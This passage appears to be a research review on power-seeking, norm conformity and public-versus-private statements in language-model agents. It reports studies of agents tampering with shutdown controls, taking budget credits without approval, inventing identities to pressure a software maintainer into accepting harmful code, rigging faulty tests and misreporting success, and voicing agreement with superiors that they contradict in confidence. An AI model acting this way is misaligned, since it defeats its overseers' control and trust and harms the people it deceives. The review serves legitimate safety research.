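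The difficulty matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to reveal relatively little about agents in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. A trader who deals with other traders is one such agent.

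Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The POWER figures are consistent with his doubt about how far agents would go. If a tenth option adds only 0.009 to POWER, an agent with even a mild dislike of harming others may not pursue it.

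Thorstad has three objections to the work by Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and an agent can want to stay switched on without wanting to disempower anyone. Another is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by adding such a network, or a sensible agent would see that its states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

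The last objection is that reassigning rewards among states doesn't show how likely any assignment is. Thorstad considers someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a reward function that favours robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the options gives many more reward functions that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

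This last objection seems right. Turner and colleagues note that some assignments may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. The theorems cover all possible reward functions, while training reaches only some of them, and experiments are needed to find out which. The same problem affects Christiano's comparison between the many goals that lead to influence-seeking and the narrow target of the intended goal. But it doesn't affect the point that an influence-seeker could pass the same tests as an honest system.

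Thorstad also argues that modern language models are less likely than simple learners to pursue a goal to absurd lengths. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a reply about a hypothetical plan is weak evidence of what an agent will do with real tools and a task to finish.

### Shortcuts at work

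In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language-model agents tasks that resemble ordinary office work on a computer. In one task, the agent has to keep cloud services running on a budget that is too small. It can scale the services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it can tamper with the controls that are about to shut down the machine it is using. A program then checked the computer's state to see whether the agent had taken such a shortcut.

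After two corrections by hand, the researchers counted shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, with rates of about 17 per cent each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The researchers also varied one feature of the situation at a time, with 210 runs for each version:

| Change | Rate before | Rate after | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
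| **Block the approved route** | 1.9% | 17.6% | +15.7 |
| **Permit the shortcut** | 1.9% | 8.1% | +6.2 |
| **Make a permitted shortcut useless** | 8.1% | 0.5% | −7.6 |
| **Describe the task as critical** | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.0 |

The third change is the best evidence that the behaviour was instrumental, because agents free to take the shortcut almost never did when it gained them nothing. A review of the agents' records confirmed that 83 of the cases were shortcuts taken for the sake of the task, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the approved route first. This looks more like bending a rule to finish a job than gathering power for later. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. They also did not test whether agents with different final goals converge on the same means, since every shortcut served the task at hand.

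### A rate that rose and then fell

If training a model to pursue rewards teaches it the value of power, power-seeking should increase during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. The model's last stage of training was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. Each version answered the same 76 prompts about situations such as an impending shutdown or a chance to deceive, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the relevant kind of instrumental reasoning.

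| Stage of training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| **After learning from example answers** | 25.0% |
| **After learning from pairs of better and worse answers** | 38.2% |
| **Step 200 of reinforcement learning** | 46.1% |
| **Step 800** | 22.4% |
| **Final model** | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The later increase from 38.2 to 46.1 per cent amounts to six answers, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak. The fall is better supported, because the two judges agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's answers and the rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5 per cent after the first stage to 22.4 per cent at the end. However, the researchers cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned for longer, some may have hit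 that limit before they reached a plan.

The study is evidence against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning leads to more power-seeking. But influence over others would do little to help a model rewarded for solving equations, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the reward depended on other agents.

### Pressure on a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. In the most serious case, according to the institute's account quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by influencing its maintainer. The agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who noticed the problem and refused. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

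In 10 of 122 runs of the challenge, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's figures in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute had set a technical challenge, so the agent itself came up with pressuring the maintainer as a means. This is a clearer case of instrumental influence than anything in the office tasks, though a single case can't establish how common such behaviour is.

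### Power among agents who remember

Very little of this work involves agents who meet again and can respond to each other's past conduct.

| Work | Contact with other agents | Can others respond to past conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| **Turner and colleagues** | None modelled separately | No |
| **Harris and Suo** | The same two agents over many steps | No, the human reacts only to current positions |
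| **Stavrianos** | One round of a game | No |
| **Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues** | None, only files and programs | No |
| **Alparslan and colleagues** | None, only written scenarios | No |
| **July 2026 test** | Real people, within a single run | Yes, but there was no lasting relationship |

One of the office tasks comes close to repeated interaction because an agent can leave hidden notes for its future sessions. But those sessions never take place, and three other tasks produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts. In the July test, the invented identities had no record of honest behavior to lose.

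The argument could change considerably if others remember how an agent has behaved. A good reputation is a source of power because it gives a trader more options, whatever the trader's final goal is. If three markets accept an honest trader and only one accepts a cheat, the honest trader's POWER is 3/4 and the cheat's is 1/2, using the random rewards from before. An agent that gains influence dishonestly can therefore lose more power than it gains.

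A trader who sells faulty watches loses business only if customers can buy elsewhere. If the trader bought every stall in every market, customers would still remember the faulty watches but would have nowhere else to go. An agent that seeks power because it is useful therefore has reason to protect its reputation while others can still punish it, and to reach a position where they no longer can.

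## Conforming to norms and adapting when they change

A trader who moves to a new market has to find out where buyers look for watches, whether the stallholders haggle, and how they treat someone who calls out to a neighbour's customer. The contract covers none of this, but a trader who gets it wrong loses sales and goodwill. An agent with almost any goal therefore has a reason to learn the local customs, follow them, and notice when they change.

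### Conventions and norms

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from norms by the beliefs that people's preferences depend on. A preference is conditional if someone wants to follow a pattern only while they believe certain things about other people. People want to follow a convention, such as where to set up a watch stall, as long as they believe others follow it. To want to follow a norm, they must also believe that others think they should follow it and may punish them if they don't. Leaving a neighbour's customer alone means giving up a possible sale every time, so the trader wouldn't do it just because the others did.

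*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms in terms of behaviour. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce mainly because of precedent, such as answering the phone with "hello". A sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it among people who need not know each other. A sanction can work even when the offender is absent, because anyone who hears the gossip learns what the group disapproves of.

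Sanctioning is then also a convention that newcomers have to learn. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of an anthropologist who lived with Inuit people and missed their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to make the warnings stronger and stronger.

This account suits language-model agents because testing it requires only a memory and a record of behaviour. Suppose someone edits an agent's log, replacing "hello" with "duck duck duck". The agent was following precedent if it starts greeting people that way, and does so more often as more entries are changed. If it keeps saying "hello", it had some other reason for doing so.

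### When compliance pays

Suppose that calling out to a neighbour's customer is worth g to the trader. With probability p, the neighbours respond by refusing to mind the trader's stall at lunch, which costs s. With probability q, the story gets around and lowers the trader's discounted future earnings by D. A trader who cares only about earnings follows the norm if

g < ps + qD

Suppose the call is worth 6 and losing a lunch hour is a loss of 10. If the neighbours refuse to help 40 per cent of the time, the expected sanction is 4. Suppose also that the story spreads half the time, and that the trader then loses 2 a day for the next five days. At δ = 0.9, those losses have a present value of 7.4, so the expected loss of standing is 3.7.

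| Situation | Expected sanction | Expected loss of standing | Total | Does a call worth 6 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary day** | 4 | 3.7 | 7.7 | No |
| **Last day at this market** | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| **Neighbours gossip but still help** | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | Yes |
| **Neighbours notice half as often** | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | Yes |

The trader's goal is the same in every row. Nothing in the condition depends on whether the norm does anyone any good, either.

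Some designers penalize an agent for breaking norms even when nobody is watching. In Oldenburg and Tan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), an agent subtracts from its reward a penalty for breaking a norm, weighted by how strongly it believes the norm exists. If the penalty is 10 and the agent is 70 per cent sure of the norm, it subtracts 7 and passes up a call worth 6, however well hidden. Respect for norms is therefore part of the agent's stated objective, though the agent still has to discover which norms exist.

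### Who does the punishing

The neighbour who refuses to mind the stall may start a quarrel or lose a favour later, while deterring the trader benefits the whole market. Suppose the neighbour loses 1 by punishing and prevents one future call that would make some stallholder lose 6. If 20 stallholders are equally likely to be the victim, the neighbour's own share of the benefit is 0.3. Each stallholder would rather leave the punishing to somebody else, and if they all do, p falls to zero and the norm collapses.

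The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested in 1986 that groups solve this with a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. If a stallholder who lets an offence pass has a 30 per cent chance of a penalty worth 5, the expected loss is 1.5. Punishing the offence loses them only 1, so it becomes the better choice. But somebody then has to punish those who let the non-punishers off, and so on. One way to end this regress is a single rule that anyone who should have punished and didn't loses good standing, whatever the original offence. Some reputation rules work like this, because they count helping a bad partner as bad.

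Metanorms can also protect the wrong behaviour. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and others in which language-model agents evolved strategies written in ordinary language. Some groups came to punish non-punishers. But when prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with nearly every agent cheating and the agents punishing those who punished cheats. The experimenters thought the agents had come to see punishment as disrupting order.

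Punishment can also leave a group worse off. In a donation game by Vallinder and Hughes, which Anagnou and Salge also discuss, agents could spend resources to punish each other. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources.

### Agents that learn what a group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studied conformity to norms in reinforcement learners, before language models became the usual subjects. The agents could zap each other, and all of them had access to a record of who had zapped whom and in what circumstances. Each agent trained a classifier, a small network, to predict whether the group would disapprove of another agent's recent behavior. The agent then received a bonus for zapping agents its classifier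 flagged and a penalty, twice as large, for zapping anyone else.

In one game, the agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Berries of one colour grew faster the more of the field that colour covered, so the group did best by agreeing on a single colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. Planting took time that an agent could have spent eating, so each preferred to leave the planting to others. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, which made it easy to spot agents that ate without planting.

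Over 20 runs, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average in groups with the classifier. These groups also earned more than groups without it, even after Vinitsky and colleagues subtracted the penalties for being zapped. The amount of zapping hardly changed, so the gain came from a change in whom the agents zapped. Some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. Their classifiers learned from a few early accidents that planting blue was acceptable, and punishment then kept the field blue.

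These agents complied with norms to avoid zaps, but they punished because their designers rewarded them for it. The designers therefore assumed an answer to Axelrod's problem. The agents were also bad at revising what they had learned. Vinitsky and colleagues froze each classifier after 50 million steps because, in a second game, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then lost most of their gains. One possible reason is that once an offence disappears, the classifier gets no more examples of it and loses the ability to recognise it.

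In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster and colleagues wrote the classifier by hand instead. Some berries in their game were poisonous, but the harm came later, so agents struggled to learn to avoid them. A rule made eating them punishable. Groups that also had a pointless rule against eating a harmless berry became better at enforcing and obeying the useful rule, because the pointless one gave them more practice at punishing.

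Learning from punishment is slow, and agents in a well-behaved group see little of it. Oldenburg and Tan's agents learn from compliance instead. Each assumes that the others share some set of rules and looks for behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. Suppose an agent gives a 5 per cent chance to a rule against taking apples from someone else's territory. It then sees a hungry agent walk past such apples, which it considers three times as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't. Three such sightings raise its belief in the rule to 59 per cent.

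Agents of this kind needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learned from sanctions, and groups kept their norms as newcomers replaced experienced members. The agents learn quickly because they assume that everybody shares the same rules, but this assumption could also lead them to mistake a coincidence for a rule. If they then follow it, they give the next newcomer evidence for it.

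### How a few agents tip a convention

Researchers often study changing conventions with the naming game, in which two players at a time try to choose the same name for something. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 copies of a language model. Two agents met at random and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its last five encounters, and its prompt never mentioned a wider population. Even so, with three of the four models, the whole group had agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round.

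Once everyone uses the old name, an agent benefits from switching only if its partner is more likely than not to use the new one. A minority can still bring about a change, because agents don't see the whole population. Suppose each agent copies whichever name most of its last five partners used, and that 25 per cent of a large population are committed to the new name and never change. At first, about 10 per cent of the others will have met the new name in at least three of their last five encounters. They start to use it, which raises its total share to 33 per cent. This leads more agents to switch, and the share rises to 40, 49 and 61 per cent until everybody has changed. If only 10 per cent are committed, the share stops at about 11 per cent. The tipping point under this simple rule is roughly 17 per cent.

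Theoretical models of committed minorities put the tipping point between 10 and 40 per cent of the population, and an experiment with people found it at about 25 per cent. Flint Ashery and colleagues found much more variation among language models. They gave each group two possible names, let it settle on one, and added agents that always used the other. The share needed to tip the convention ranged from 2 per cent, a single agent in a Llama-3 population of 48, to 67 per cent, a majority, with Llama-2. Leibo and colleagues argue that individuals can't change a convention on their own, but a weak convention among agents with short memories seems to be an exception.

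Some conventions were weak because of a bias that appeared only through interaction. Llama-3.1 agents with no history chose the letters Q and M about equally often. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed to match both times chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q, then M, and also failed both times chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time overall, and each success with M made them more likely to choose it later. When the researchers started a Llama-3.1 population on Q, it switched to M without any committed agents.

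Critics objected that models may have read about such games in training, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a word that has just worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites the collective bias and the tipping points, neither of which follows from repeating successful words. This answers the charge of triviality well, but the objection about training data less completely, since a model that had read about naming games might well know that players are supposed to converge. However, such reading would hardly explain why the model came to favour M over Q.

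### Agreement without a reward

Agents also converge when they gain nothing by it. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) describes an experiment in which each agent held one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents saw everyone else's choices and chose again, with no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most models drifted towards the more popular option until the group agreed. The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached it at 1,000, the largest size tested.

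The same research group then gave agents choices on which models do have a preference. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's probability of choosing the first of two opinions as

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning. tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When β = 2 and the model leans slightly towards the first opinion (h = 0.1), an agent in an evenly divided group chooses that opinion 60 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group hold the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6 per cent of the time, and the group stays with an opinion it would not have reached from an even start. If h were 0.3, the group would drift back to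 the first opinion.

De Marzo and colleagues fitted this curve to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60 per cent of the pairs could trap a group of Gemma 3 27B agents in this way, and about 30 per cent could trap a group of ChatGPT agents. In one test, they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and removed them once the majority had changed its opinion about gender classification. The new majority remained. On renewable energy, where the model's leaning was strong, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

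The new opinion outlasted the agents that caused it, although no agent had internalised it. The agents had no memory and their parameters never changed. Each was responding to the current majority, which consisted of other agents doing the same. A pattern can therefore survive the loss of its original cause without individual agents having come to value it.

New conventions spread less readily outside such tidy experiments. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) tracks names that agents coined in more than 2.5 million messages across simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on, and those spread mostly among agents close to the one that coined them. Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network. In an essay on shared vocabularies, Baronchelli (2026)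 describes a simulated world where "the ledger remembers" came to mean that past actions would count against an agent. The phrase is a convention for talking about reputation, but its use doesn't show that any agent behaved better because of it.

### A cheat that spreads

An agent that adapts to its group can also adopt the group's bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents from six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

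Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, and 7 per cent of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that showed everyone's earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Every OpenAI model in the study also cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

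In the first round, when the file was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members with an empty file cheated when it was missing.

Vaid's explanation is that agents infer from acceptance what the group tolerates, as when people litter more where others have littered. Another possibility is that they simply learn a working method from the file. The experiments suggest that both matter. When agents saw a cheat together with the label and the sentence about acceptance, 81 of 84 cheated. In a separate experiment, agents saw a cheat without the label or the sentence, and 54 of 84 cheated. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the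 acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one went on to cheat.

To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't spread on every task.

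The habit also depended on what was in the agent's input. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat 70 per cent of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The experiments did not change any model's parameters, and clearing the conversation removed most of the effect.

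Following the group here defeats the stated task. The software's owner wants working code and asks to hear about a broken test, but gets a report that all tests passed and code written to give a wrong answer. The agents needed neither a hidden goal nor a threat from their teammates to produce this result.

Honest agents could reduce cheating by warning their teammates early. When a file of six unlabelled submissions contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Honest agents that kept quiet may have slightly increased cheating. After seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty file.

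### Norms or only regularities

Whether any of these agents have norms depends partly on the definition. Anagnou and Salge want one that doesn't presuppose human psychology, and propose three tests for any group of agents:

1. Does behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. Does the pattern disappear if the agents can no longer reward or punish each other? If it persists, did the same group maintain it in that way earlier?
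3. If the group starts again under similar conditions, can it settle on a different pattern?

The second test excludes animals that all drink at the only water hole. The third excludes cases such as trading firms racing to react to prices a few milliseconds sooner. The firms put pressure on each other, but every such market ends up at the highest speed technology allows. The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied do better on this test, since they punished price cuts and settled on different prices in different runs.

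Anagnou and Salge count the naming game as a norm because each agent can raise or lower its partner's score and different runs end with different names. But whether it qualifies can depend on group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated very large groups using choice probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Groups above it fail the third test, even though their members follow the same rules as those in smaller groups.

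Under Bicchieri's definition, or that of Leibo and colleagues, the naming game produces a convention rather than a norm. When two agents fail to match, both lose points under the game's rules, but neither disapproves of the other. This narrower use of "norm" seems better for predicting how agents will adapt. An agent following a convention should switch when enough of its partners do, whereas one that complies only to avoid punishment should stop when the punishment stops, even if everyone else still complies.

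The agents that agreed without a reward don't have a norm by any of these definitions, because none could penalize another for disagreeing. Anagnou and Salge discuss a simpler case where a single model gives up a correct answer after reading that several scripted participants gave a wrong one. They call this an emulated regularity. People once upheld conformity by rewarding and punishing one another, and the model learned to conform from their writing without ever belonging to such a group. Anagnou and Salge suggest that such a tendency could become the basis of a real norm if agents could sanction each other.

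Vaid says the automatic check provided a group norm for cheating. The results only partly fit this description. Acceptance made cheating more common, but most agents also copied an unlabelled cheat, and in the networks cheating spread without any approval. Nobody punished honest agents, although the check rejected their code. The pattern therefore looks more like imitation with some official encouragement than a norm the agents upheld among themselves.

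A better test would let the agents reward and punish each other's submissions, take that power away in some groups, and run each version many times. Anagnou and Salge add that testers should measure what agents do rather than what they say, because a language model may apologise and promise to change after a sanction, then do the same thing again.

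## Language models that speak differently in public and in private

Suppose the owner of the market asks the stallholders at a meeting whether the new awnings are a good idea. A stallholder who hopes for a better spot next year may praise the awnings there and complain about them at home. The difference between the two remarks suggests that the stallholder wants to please the owner, which neither remark shows alone.

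Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, looked for the same kind of difference in language models by comparing what an agent told its counterpart with what it said off the record. The two often conflicted when public agreement was in the agent's interest. They call this latent objective emergence, meaning that an agent begins to base its decision on a social aim, such as protecting its career, that nobody gave it as an objective. The term refers to a pattern in what models write, not to a hidden motive.

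### One question, two answers

Each run is a debate between two copies of the same model in unequal roles. In the first scenario, an early-career researcher and a senior coauthor decide whether to submit a manuscript. In the second, a manager and a senior leader decide whether to promote the leader's favoured candidate. In the third, the policy director of an environmental group and the chair of its coalition decide whether to endorse a climate bill. The roles give the junior and senior agents reasons to favour opposite decisions.

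The debate lasts five rounds. At each turn, an agent fills in a confidential survey and gives a confidential answer, then does the same in public. Both answers begin with a decision, such as "promote" or "do not promote". Only the public answer enters the shared history, so neither agent can see any confidential answer in later turns, including its own. The agents are not told to agree, persuade or win, and they are not told how many rounds remain.

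The researchers ran every scenario in five contexts. The baseline described only the agents' roles. Two contexts added a paragraph that strengthened the junior agent's own leaning. Two others gave the junior agent a reason to agree with the senior one, either a past favour or the senior agent's upcoming influence on a decision about the junior agent's tenure, promotion or funding. With ten models and five repeats of each combination, there were 750 debates.

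In the baseline, the junior agent's public and confidential decisions differed in 2.8 per cent of turns. When the extra paragraph strengthened its own leaning, they differed in 0.5 per cent, and when agreement was useful, in 39.9 per cent. The senior agent's decisions differed in only 0.6 per cent of turns in those last contexts, so asking for a confidential answer does not by itself produce a gap. The junior agent's results varied greatly between models:

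| Model | Answers differed, past favour | Answers differed, future decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| **Grok 4** | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| **GLM-5** | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| **Qwen 3.5 397B** | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| **MiniMax M2.7** | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 13.3% | 12.0% |
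| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this table, and the results vary too much to guess reliably how the newer models behave.

The reasons the agents gave changed along with their decisions. The researchers removed the decisions from each pair of answers and used a program to check whether the remaining texts contradicted each other. It found contradictions in 19.4 per cent of pairs when agreement was useful, compared with 2.1 per cent in the baseline. Survey answers changed much less, with 6.6 per cent switching between agreement and disagreement, up from 2.6 per cent.

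A small gap between public and private answers doesn't show that an agent resisted the pressure. With a future decision at stake, Claude Opus 4.6 sided with the senior agent in public in 27 of 75 turns, and in 20 of those it also did so in private. In those 20 turns, it may have changed its assessment or deferred to the senior agent in both answers.

### The promotion committee

One debate between two copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows the pattern. The junior agent plays a mid-level manager who wants evidence of sustained performance before promoting anyone. The senior agent plays a leader sponsoring a candidate who has had some visible successes but may not be ready. The added paragraph reminds the manager that this leader's support was decisive in the manager's own promotion.

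In the first round, the manager opposes the promotion both in public and in confidence. In the second, it supports the promotion in public, praising the leadership's "bold, proactive support" for new talent and mentioning its own advancement. It votes for the promotion in every later round, but opposes it in all five of its confidential answers.

The manager also explains its public answers in its confidential ones. In the third round, it writes that it agreed "to preserve internal cohesion". In the fifth, it says its public vote was meant to "honor my sponsor's influence" and keep up momentum, and adds that the case for promotion is still too weak.

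The researchers chose this debate to illustrate one pattern, in which a model changes its position once in public but never in its confidential answers. Not all explanations were as explicit as the manager's, but even models whose public and confidential answers rarely differed sometimes gave one that was. In one of the climate debates, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in confidence that it had moved to endorsement because withholding support "risked coalition funding".

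### What the confidential answer can show

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential answer only as a second output to compare with the public one, and warn against taking it as what the model really believes. Their design gives another reason for caution, because by the fifth round the manager could not see its earlier confidential answers. It saw a role description that favoured delay and a public record of votes for promotion, and its remark about the sponsor reconciles the two. That remark may describe what led to the public votes, or the model may have made up a plausible explanation afterwards.

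The prompt also gave the agent an opinion and a reason to hide it. According to the manager's role description, the manager would be inclined to delay the promotion on the evidence alone. When a future decision is at stake, the prompt adds that opposing the promotion on the record could affect how the leader judges the manager's own readiness. In the climate version, the agent reads that groups that disregard unity will probably not get funding. Nobody told the agent to protect its career or its funding, but it only had to act on the reason it was given. Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms, by contrast, had to learn on their own that price cuts would bring retaliation.

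Still, mentioning a social risk was not enough to make public and private answers diverge. In the promotion and climate scenarios, one of the contexts that supported the junior agent's own leaning also warned that open opposition could damage its standing and that supporting a failure could bring criticism. Across all three scenarios, public and private answers in this context differed in at most 2.7 per cent of turns for any model. The models seem to have responded to which side offered more, not just to the mention of a professional risk.

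The source of that response is less clear. The models' parameters did not change during the debates, and each debate ended before anyone decided on tenure, promotion or funding, so the agents could not have learned from the consequences. But they had been trained on a large body of human writing, which includes many accounts of employees who agree with the boss in a meeting and complain afterwards. A model could reproduce this behaviour without working out that agreement would benefit the character it was playing.

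This experiment mainly uses one of the tests for telling such cases apart, which is to hide the action from the audience. The results are evidence against a fixed habit of agreeing. But people also speak more freely in confidence, so the results don't show whether a model calculated that agreeing would serve its ends or copied the behavior from people. Retelling the scenarios with invented roles and explicit payoffs would help. Researchers could also leave out the sentence that gives the manager its opinion, and let the senior agent make a real decision about the junior agent in a later round.

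### Past favours and future decisions

In a repeated game, an agent that agrees only to gain something later should care about a coming promotion review and ignore an old favour, unless failing to return the favour would make others less likely to help it later. The results at first seem to contradict this, because the public and private answers differed more often after a past favour (45.6 per cent of turns) than before a future decision (34.1 per cent).

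However, the gap between the answers is a poor measure of pressure, because it disappears if the agent gives way in both. Averaging the agreement rates for the ten models gives a different picture:

| Context | Agreed in public | Agreed in confidence | Answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| **Past favour** | 44.3% | 12.5% | 45.6% |
| **Future decision** | 53.3% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

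The prospect of a future decision had the larger effect on what agents said in public, as the theory predicts. It also had a larger effect on what they said in private, so the gap between their public and private statements was smaller.

The table also shows that the confidential answer was not always the more independent one. The agreement rates imply that in 52 of the 342 turns where the answers differed after a past favour, the junior agent sided with its benefactor only in confidence. Grok 4, for example, emphasised formal criteria in public but wrote in confidence that it supported the promotion out of "gratitude for the senior leader's decisive role in my own advancement". When a future decision was at stake, DeepSeek V3.2's answers differed in 16 turns, and in 14 of them it agreed with the senior agent only in confidence. In one confidential answer, it cited the coauthor's influence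 over tenure as a reason why "my actual view is to delay". A tester who took the confidential answers as honest assessments would have misread these cases.

The considerable effect of past favours could come from a norm of gratitude that the models learned from human text, or from an expectation of further help. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because the two contexts also differ in other ways. In the manuscript scenario, the past favour is public praise for the junior researcher's rigour, which gives the researcher a reputation to maintain.

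### Named ballots and performance reviews

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, varied the social situation in a model's prompt one sentence at a time. The model had to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave it a private preference for one fruit and several colleagues who preferred the other. There was no correct answer, so the colleagues' opinions were evidence of little besides their own preferences.

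Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Also telling the models that the vote would count in a performance review increased conformity in five of the six. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the review.

Four models also conformed more with regular teammates than with people they would never work with again. A fifth, the larger of two Llama models, already conformed every time under a named ballot, so its rate could not rise. The increase in the other four may reflect concern for future dealings, but the regular teammates were also described as having worked together before, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

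Like the debates, these votes had no real consequences, and the prompt specified both the private preference and the social stakes. But the task was so trivial that the choice involved almost no considerations besides that preference and the reactions of others. In one Llama model, the researchers compared the change in internal activity caused by a named ballot with the change caused by telling the model that the colleagues had seen the room. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. This suggests that the model processed social pressure and useful information differently, although both led it to choose the same fruit.

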